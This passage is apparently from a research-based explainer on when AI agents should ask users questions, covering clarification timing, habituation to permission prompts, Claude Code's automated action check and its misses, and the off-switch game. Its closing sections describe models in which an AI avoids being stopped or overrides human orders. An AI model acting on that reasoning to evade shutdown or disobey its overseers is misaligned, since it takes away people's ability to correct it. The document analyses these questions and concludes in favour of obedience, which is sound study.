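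In that experiment, 12% to 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. The earlier calculations assumed 2% of answers are wrong. If 15% are wrong, a question costs $1, and a wrong reading costs $20, the assistant should ask only when its confidence is below 0.80, instead of 0.93. Choosing between two colleagues is probably easier than describing a product, but a designer should measure the error rate with the actual question.

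### Checking less after answering

Good questions can also make people less careful with the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 180 people who used a chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the rest got recommendations immediately. Each question offered two options, with an advantage and a drawback of each.

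Every participant completed three tasks. The assistant's recommendation met all the stated requirements in one task and broke one requirement in each of the other two. For example, it might recommend a smart lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after two weeks when they needed it within one.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
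| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They also accepted more good recommendations. However, they accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

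Zheng and colleagues point out that the questions both created a sense of being understood and made the recommendation fit the person's preferences. The assistant picked preferences at random for people who answered no questions, so those people had more reason to request changes. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often people identified the fault in writing, and nobody had to live with the decision.

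An office assistant that has just asked whether an email should go to Patel or Moreno shouldn't rely on the user to notice that it attached the wrong draft. It should check the attachment itself and show the file name next to the recipient's name.

### Waiting for a natural break

Interruption research tests whether the same question is less annoying at a different moment. The usual reason to expect a difference is that people have attention to spare between tasks (Bailey and Konstan, 2006).

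In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and another began. The researchers predicted that the points most people agreed on would be good moments to interrupt. Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarized videos and searched the web. At a good, bad or random moment, a news item filled the screen, and they had to pick a headline for it. In the editing task, a good moment was just after someone finished a correction, and a bad one was while they were making it.

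Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49% higher. The paper's introduction calls the 56% a reduction from the bad moments, which would be a larger effect. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took. Compared with random moments, good moments reliably reduced only the feeling of time pressure. Random moments are the fairer comparison for a designer, because a system that ignores timing won't always interrupt at a bad moment.

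Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that questions about a person's own work were no less disruptive than questions about unrelated matters. They had 48 people answer emails as a human resources manager while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The supervisor asked about human resources in one condition and about unrelated matters, such as a company party, in another.

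In an experiment by Mark and colleagues, people took 22.8 minutes to finish a set of emails without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the interruptions themselves. Interrupted people made no more mistakes, but their stress was higher, at more than 9 on a 20-point scale compared with 6.9, whether or not the questions were on the same topic as the emails. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. A team that measured only lost working time could therefore conclude that its questions barely burdened users, even if those users were under much more stress. The experiment didn't vary when people were interrupted, so it can't show how much of that stress better timing would have prevented.

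Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as they worked on their own projects. A coding assistant in their editor made 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came after a commit, which records a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that came after they had rejected an AI edit.

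This fits the idea of natural breaks, but the suggestions differed in content as well as timing. The assistant offered to review finished code after a commit, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. Developers also took 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions and 101 seconds to interpret ones they had requested, but this could be because the well-timed suggestions were simpler as well as better timed.

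A well-timed message still needs useful content. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53% of an assistant's 398 unrequested actions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged with 67% of the actions that came after they ran a program, but ignored about half of those that came after they finished a block of code, which also seems like a natural break. Many of the messages at that point only acknowledged the code and asked if the programmer needed more help.

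### How soon an agent needs the answer

Waiting for a break may annoy the user less, but a language-model agent may meanwhile be building on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed necessary information from tasks in three benchmarks to make 84 variants, then ran four models from late 2025 on them more than 6,000 times. One model was tested on only one benchmark.

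In some runs the agent got the full instructions, and in others some of the information was missing throughout. In the rest, a message supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model normally needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions themselves, so the experiment measured the effect of timing separately from the ability to notice that information was missing.

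The table shows success when either the goal (such as the format of the result) or an input (such as which database to use) was missing. Success means at least one of three attempts worked.

| Missing information and type of task | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, using tools (MCP-Atlas) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
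| Goal, office work (TheAgentCompany) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Goal, repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, using tools (MCP-Atlas) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Input, office work (TheAgentCompany) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Input, repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

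The top row shows the steepest decline. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a format for spreadsheets, and the models assumed a different one. An agent that learned the right format 10% of the way through the task produced the correct file from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action, and the agent needed to know the goal almost before it started.

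That row is based on 18 pairings of a task with a model. Fourteen succeeded when the information came at 10%, nine at 30% and seven at 70%. The other benchmarks don't show the same decline. In office work, when the goal was missing, the timing of the information made no reliable difference to success, since agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions. In code repair, learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71.

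Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task, because agents can find some of them by exploring. The code-repair results support this, and an input was still useful there at 90%. In the tool tasks, however, most of the benefit had gone by 30%, when success was only 0.03 higher than for agents that were never given the input. The researchers also warn in their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. This was true of inputs in the tool tasks, where success fell to 0.25 at 90%, but not in code repair.

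Success declined more gradually when the missing information was a constraint, such as a rule about which records to include. In code repair, success fell from 0.81 when the agent received the constraint 10% of the way through to 0.68 at 90%, and was 0.56 when the agent never received it. Late answers also wasted work. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from zero at 10% to 22% at 90%.

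In a separate test, three of the models could choose when to ask a simulated user questions. Each model had 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks, with instructions that warned of missing information and told the model to ask.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
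| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The models that asked questions did so long after the early period when clarification helped most in the tool tasks. But these sessions used office tasks, where the timing of clarification about a missing goal had made no reliable difference, so they don't prove that late questions caused the failures. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is odd because it asked questions in only about half of the sessions, even though every task was missing something. Claude asked fewer questions and succeeded more often, possibly because its questions were better, though the models differ in many other ways.

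### Choosing the moment

The start of a task is usually a good time to ask questions, for both the user and the agent, because someone who has just sent a request still has the details in mind and hasn't turned to anything else. The agent should check its records quickly, then ask all its questions about the goal in one message before it begins. It can spend a little longer looking for missing inputs, but should ask about them early if the search fails.

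An agent may discover that it is missing information only after work has begun, when the user may be busy with something else. It should then continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer and hold the question until the user reaches a break, for example by sending a message or returning to the assistant. If no such work is left, it should weigh the harm from delay against the annoyance of an interruption. It should never take an irreversible step on a guess just because the user hasn't reached a break.

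Suppose the agent's best guess is 80% likely to be right, and each minute of work on a wrong guess costs 50 cents to redo. Continuing on that guess loses 10 cents a minute on average. If asking at a break costs the user $1 and asking immediately costs $1.50, the agent should wait if it expects a break within five minutes and otherwise ask at once. At 95% confidence, the limit rises to 20 minutes. The limit is shorter if there is a deadline or if the guess is expensive to reverse.

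The weakest part of this rule is its assumption that waiting saves 50 cents. The interruption experiments measured annoyance in people doing short tasks, and none involved an agent whose work could go wrong while a question was held. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, the information arrived without disturbing anyone. A product team could collect the missing evidence by randomly choosing whether to ask mid-task questions immediately or hold them until the next break, then comparing wrong answers, discarded work and how many users turn the questions off.

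## What happens when people are asked too often

Asking too often has two separate effects. Habituation makes people answer carelessly, which raises *e*, the answer error rate in the cost formula. Annoyance makes people get rid of the questions. Even a user who reads every question properly may decide they aren't worth the interruption and switch them off, or grant a permission so broad that the system no longer has to ask.

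A remedy for one effect can make the other worse. A brighter, animated dialog may regain a habituated user's attention, but it gives an annoyed user another reason to turn the dialogs off. The effects also look different in the logs, where a habituated user's answers appear as a long run of quick approvals and an annoyed user's answers soon stop.

Nearly all the evidence comes from warnings and approval prompts, so it applies only indirectly to clarifying questions.

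### Security warnings

Brain imaging gives the most direct evidence of habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the effect over a five-day working week. Each day, fifteen people spent about half an hour in a scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw pictures of warnings from browsers, antivirus programs and other software for three seconds each, and rated how severe each one was. Each of the 40 warnings appeared four times a day. Half always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a red background, a warning symbol or an animation.

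People's eyes paused on an average of 9.1 points per viewing of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

Rating pictures in a scanner is very different from using a computer, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones and saw warnings about app permissions instead of browser warnings. Every weekday, the students had to install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions told students never to accept four of these, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card, and a quiz checked that they knew all four. Students who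 reviewed too many apps that requested a forbidden permission risked losing course credit.

| Appearance of the warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Different each time | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of those were risky, so a modest number of prompts was enough to cause the decline. Habituation may not explain all of it, because after two weeks without any photos disappearing, a student could reasonably conclude that the warnings were exaggerated, and each rejection meant finding another app. But both groups had those reasons, so the 21-point gap between them at the end must come from how the warnings looked.

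Habituated users can also miss changes to a prompt's text. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its message changed.

### Reminders and drug alerts in clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccination, and nearly 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

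Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations, overload and desensitization. In overload, clinicians get too many uninformative messages to pick out the useful ones. In desensitization, a particular alert works well at first and then loses its effect, as habituation would predict.

The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

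Suppose each additional reminder causes acceptance to fall by 30%, and clinicians accept 40% of reminders when a visit brings only one. They would then accept 28% when there are two, about 20% when there are three, and 14% when there are four.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
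| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

Ancker and colleagues found that a fourth reminder lowers the total number that clinicians act on. The median in their study was 3.2 reminders per visit. They compared different clinicians rather than the same ones with more and fewer reminders, so the true effect may be smaller.

They found no sign of desensitization. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one got a response that peaked at the start and then declined. That reminder was for flu shots, and patients who came in late in the season had probably already had theirs elsewhere. The result conflicts less with the experiments on warnings than it seems to, because six reminders are few and the clinicians had already seen thousands in the same format, so they may have been habituated before the new ones arrived.

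A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, because they often know something about the patient that the software doesn't. Ancker and colleagues could not tell which of more than a million alerts deserved attention. Clinicians who had dismissed a drug alert for a patient dismissed it again 99.9% of the time, which could reflect habit or a decision they had already made. A newer review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, makes the same point and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

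Other reviews have found annoyance as well as inattention. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from monitors that patients wear. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and positive in 14. In some hospitals, staff who found the alarms unsustainable disabled them, which also removes any alarm for a patient in real danger.

### Cookie banners

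Unlike a drug alert, a cookie banner often comes from a site that profits from one of the answers. Each site also asks separately, so none of them bears the combined burden on users. noyb, a privacy organization, puts that burden at billions of clicks a year in Europe. The figure comes from a campaigner and counts clicks, so it is better evidence of annoyance than of whether people read the banners.

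In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rules to reduce how often websites ask visitors for cookie consent. The law firm Freshfields reports in *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe* that sites would have to let visitors refuse with a single click, then wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. Sites would also have to respect a preference set once in the browser, though media organizations would be exempt from this requirement.

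The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a weaker version on October 21, 2026. It removed the article on browser preferences and cut the wait to four months, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. It also listed six purposes for which sites don't need consent, including measuring their audience. None of this is law, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, probably in February 2027 according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*.

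Under the two versions, someone who regularly visits 50 sites and refuses each time could see 100 banners a year with a six-month wait before sites ask again, or 150 with a four-month wait. The browser setting would replace nearly all of these banners with one answer. The Council's exemptions also reduce the count by dropping questions that its members consider unnecessary.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

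Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them, which could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were joining a general coding study. Once in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not have run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each action before it happens, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

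| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated check missed 116 commands. Testers caught 5% of these, so adding a tester to the check would have stopped only six more.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop may be due to habituation, but the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

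Annoyed users change their settings to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. In addition, 62% had either switched off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users who allow Python because they are tired of harmless prompts give up much more control than the wording of the rule suggests.

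### How much Anthropic's figures prove

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with its own check. The 13.6% could also be too low or too high for real users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, and someone with years of work on the machine might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large, though, that neither bias is likely to reverse it.

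The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The plans aren't a clean comparison either. Users reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using another model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

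Evidence from outside the company is consistent with this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews in which 400 repeat reviewers assessed code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for code written by humans fell over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The paper attributes the trend to habituation, though reviewers may also have learned which of the agents' work they could trust. It doesn't report whether reviewers missed more bugs.

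*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of incidents in which agents had damaged or exposed files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Another common problem, in 31 reports, was a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage or exposure.

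Little is known about what users think when they see a prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) notes that no earlier study had looked at how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests.

### The cost of catching one dangerous command

Suppose a coding agent shows 10,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and the user spends five seconds on each prompt. Reviewing them all takes almost 14 hours. If the user stops 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, they stop 1.36 on average, which works out to about 10 hours of review per command stopped. At the 5% rate from the long sessions, it takes about 28 hours.

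A user's approval is also weak evidence that a command is safe. Before the user answers, a command has a 0.10% chance of being dangerous. If the user approves 97% of prompts, an approved command still has a 0.09% chance of being dangerous.

More careful reading doesn't necessarily reduce the time spent per dangerous command caught. A user who spent 30 seconds on each prompt and stopped 80% of the dangerous commands would need 83 hours to catch eight, again about 10 hours each. Only two would get through instead of eight or nine, but hardly anyone will spend two working weeks reading prompts.

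Spending ten hours is worthwhile to save a company's customer database, but not to save a scratch file. A user who turns off the prompts while working on a disposable copy may therefore be making a sensible decision. The setting becomes risky if it is still active the next day on a machine that can reach the real database. It makes sense for such permissions to expire at the end of a session or apply to only one folder.

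The ten dangerous commands in this example are an assumption. If the true number is one in 10,000, each catch costs about 100 hours.

### Fewer prompts

The most obvious remedy is to stop asking when the answer is predictable or no one needs it. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before irrelevant ones were removed, and still overrode 86% of those that remained.

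Some alerts need repair instead. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminded hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It appeared whenever a doctor opened that medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so doctors were interrupted about the pharmacist's unfinished work. Correcting the trigger would remove those alerts without making patients less safe. A designer can look for the same fault by listing the prompts that users dismiss most often and checking what triggers them.

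Cutting prompts can increase the number of dangerous actions that people stop. Suppose a user in long sessions stops 5% of ten dangerous commands, or 0.5 on average. The system then begins approving the safest-looking half of all commands without asking, and that half includes three of the ten dangerous ones. If having fewer prompts raises the user's rate to 17%, the user stops an average of 1.2 of the remaining seven. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and similarly finds that, past a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the outcome less safe. The paper did not test the model on people, so it doesn't show where that point lies for a real team.

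### Changing the appearance of prompts

In the field experiment with app warnings, varying the warnings' appearance reduced the decline from 32 percentage points to 11. No other remedy for habituation has such direct evidence from a randomized test. But the students saw fewer than five warnings a day for three weeks, and a programmer might see that many in a few minutes. At that rate, people could get used to the variations too.

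The students also earned course credit and up to $40 for finishing, and they couldn't turn the warnings off. Someone with that option might use it after seeing several jiggling dialogs in one morning. Designers should therefore reserve dialogs like these for unusual actions.

Changing how a prompt looks doesn't help if it gives the user too little information to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. The user also needs to see what the command would do. The earlier contract question, for example, included a warning about the private comments in the draft.

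### Blocking by default

Unlike a block, a prompt that lets work continue unless the user objects depends on the user paying attention. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compared three levels of alert at one hospital.

| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
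| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so some of the difference comes from how serious the problems were. The hospital reserved the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of cases, which is probably part of why it could use that level at all. The share of prescriptions that were stopped also doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

There is little evidence for gentler alert systems. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews tiered alerts, requiring a written reason to override serious alerts, and software that learns which alerts to suppress. Each has proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

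Blocking suits actions that are rarely right and do great harm when they are wrong. For example, Claude Code's automated check never approves sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to switch modes or run the command by hand. An office assistant could refuse to email any file with internal comments to an outside address. The user would have to remove the comments or send the file themselves, and couldn't do either by clicking absent-mindedly.

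### Automated screening

Screening uses an automated check to let most actions through and stop the doubtful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-step check. A quick filter flags anything that might be dangerous, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower step then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the complete check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

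At those rates, the check would flag about 40 of the 9,990 harmless commands in the earlier example and 8.3 of the ten dangerous ones. One in six flagged commands would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand before screening, so a person who saw only the flagged commands would have much better reason to read them.

| Arrangement | Prompts a person reads | Attention needed | Dangerous commands stopped |
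|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads every prompt for 5 seconds | 10,000 | 14 hours | 1.4 |
| Check blocks flagged commands | 0 | None | 8.3 |
| Person spends a minute on each flagged command and stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones | 48 | 48 minutes | 1.1 |
| Person spends a minute on each and stops 90% | 48 | 48 minutes | 7.5 |

Passing the doubtful cases to a person lets the 40 harmless commands go ahead, but it undoes almost everything the check achieved if people are as careless with flagged commands as the testers were with ordinary prompts. They would probably do better with 48 prompts than with 10,000, but nobody has measured how much better. Claude Code therefore blocks first and has the agent look for a safer way to do the job, which doesn't require the user's attention. The agent can also ask the user directly, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or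 20 in one session.

The check is weakest on ambiguous requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests in which automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went too far. Detecting danger more accurately would not solve this, because the missing information is what the user meant, so the agent has to ask a clarifying question before it chooses the action.

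Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on the check, when those actions could seriously damage live systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate unless reviewers see few prompts and take time over each.

### Approving a plan

Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. One plan might replace 50 prompts, so the user can spend several minutes reviewing it. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but no one has tested whether they catch more of the dangerous actions that way. A plan also can't list commands the agent will choose only after seeing earlier results, so the system still has to check that each step stays within what the user approved.

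Users who stop approving individual steps may still supervise the agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This only helps if the damage is slow enough to stop or easy to undo.

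A plan can also replace a clarifying question, because it shows the user how the system has understood the request. This works only if the uncertain choice is easy to see. If "email the draft to Chris Moreno" is the sixth of eight steps, the user may approve it as carelessly as any other prompt. The assistant should list both possible recipients at the top and let the user pick one before it writes the rest of the plan.

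## When a person's answer is better than the system's

The formula for deciding whether to ask treats people's answers as correct apart from an occasional slip. That is reasonable when the question is which Chris a user meant, but less so when a program can't classify an X-ray and passes it to a doctor, who may misread such images more often than the program does. Designers need to know why a person should make a decision before they can tell whether deferring improves it.

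### Three reasons to defer

A person may know what they want, while the system can only infer it. They may have information or skill that the system lacks. Or the choice may be theirs to make, even if they choose worse than the system would.

| Reason to defer | Example | What would count against deferring |
|---|---|---|
| The person's wishes | A user knows which Chris they meant | Careless answers are more common than wrong guesses |
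| The person's information or skill | A radiologist has seen the patient's earlier scans | The radiologist makes more mistakes on such cases than the system |
| The person's right to decide | A patient chooses whether to have an operation | The choice belongs to someone else, or the person is a small child |

Suppose a hospital's software correctly predicts how patients will be doing a year after a knee operation in 85% of cases, compared with 75% for surgeons. The hospital then has a good reason to rely on the software's forecast instead of the surgeon's, but no reason to let the software book the operation, since a patient may accept that the operation would probably help and still refuse it. Even if the software could predict with 99% accuracy which patients would regret refusing, the hospital could use that only to warn them, because their right to refuse doesn't depend on how well they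 can predict the outcome.

People can also claim a right to make a decision that depends only on skill. A radiologist, for example, has no personal right to call a tumor harmless. If software reads a certain kind of scan better, giving the radiologist the last word requires another justification, such as legal responsibility for the result.

The reason for deferring also determines whom the system should ask. It should ask the radiologist what a scan shows and the patient whether to operate. In the office example, the user knows which Chris they meant, but the company may have the right to decide whether a supplier sees its private comments.

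### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine that is unsure of a person's wishes should let that person stop it. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately, which bypasses the person, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has only probabilities for how good the action would be.

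Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

A person with perfect judgment allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gain of 4 is the harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5.

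Now suppose the person judges wrongly at rate *q*, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *q* = 6 − 10*q*,

which is better than acting only while *q* is below 0.4. For the robot that is 95% confident, the limit is 0.05. In both cases, deferring pays only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. This is the formula from the contract example with the cost of asking set to zero.

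The person's decision is valuable because it depends on whether the action is good for them. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never be an improvement on choosing the better of acting and shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

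A robot that is completely certain of a person's wishes gains nothing by deferring and loses something if the person ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result for several models of imperfect human judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about their objectives. But designers can't simply exaggerate the uncertainty, because a robot that ignores what it knows about a person's wishes is less useful to that person. In simulations, this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

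### Which mistakes people make

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In their formula, the chance of misjudging an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(|*U*|/*β*)), where a higher *β* means worse judgment. If *β* is 5, a person misjudges an action worth ±1 about 45% of the time but one worth ±10 only about 12%. This makes deferring look attractive, because the common mistakes do little harm.

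The experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts shows a different pattern. Users approved 97% of ordinary prompts, and professional testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. If the person in the game allowed good and bad actions at those rates, deferring would be worth

0.6 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.864 = 2.36.

That is a gain of only 0.36 over acting without asking, which the interruption could easily outweigh. A perfect judge would provide a gain of 4.

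The game also assumes that the person can see everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption, because an advanced system may know much that people don't. A perfectly rational person can then stop a good action for lack of information, so a robot that wants the best for that person will sometimes avoid being stopped. Better communication between the two never lowers the expected payoff, but when they can exchange only limited messages, the robot may defer less than it would with no messages at all. The original argument is therefore weakest for systems that know more than the people supervising them.

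### Should a system override an order?

A system that follows every order will repeat any mistakes people make in giving them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues against blind obedience on this basis. In its model, a person gives an order at each step. The robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then either follows the latest order or does something else.

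If the person always orders the best action, the best policy is to obey. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of the person does better on average than one that always obeys, because earlier orders help it recognize later mistakes. With enough experience, it follows an order only when it is right. The worse the person's judgment, the more the robot eventually gains, although mistakes also slow its learning. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

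They respond to their own argument by saying that the robot's model of the person will almost certainly be wrong. In their simulations, the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than the one that always obeyed. For example, an office assistant that considers only speed and price would treat an order to send a contract by courier as a mistake, although the user may want a signature on delivery.

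A robot can check whether its model is missing features by taking each early order separately and looking for a set of preferences that would make that order the best choice. If the model is adequate, the robot can nearly always find one. If it often can't, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot should obey. In the simulation, a robot that obeyed the first ten orders and used them for this check did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, systems should err on the side of obedience.

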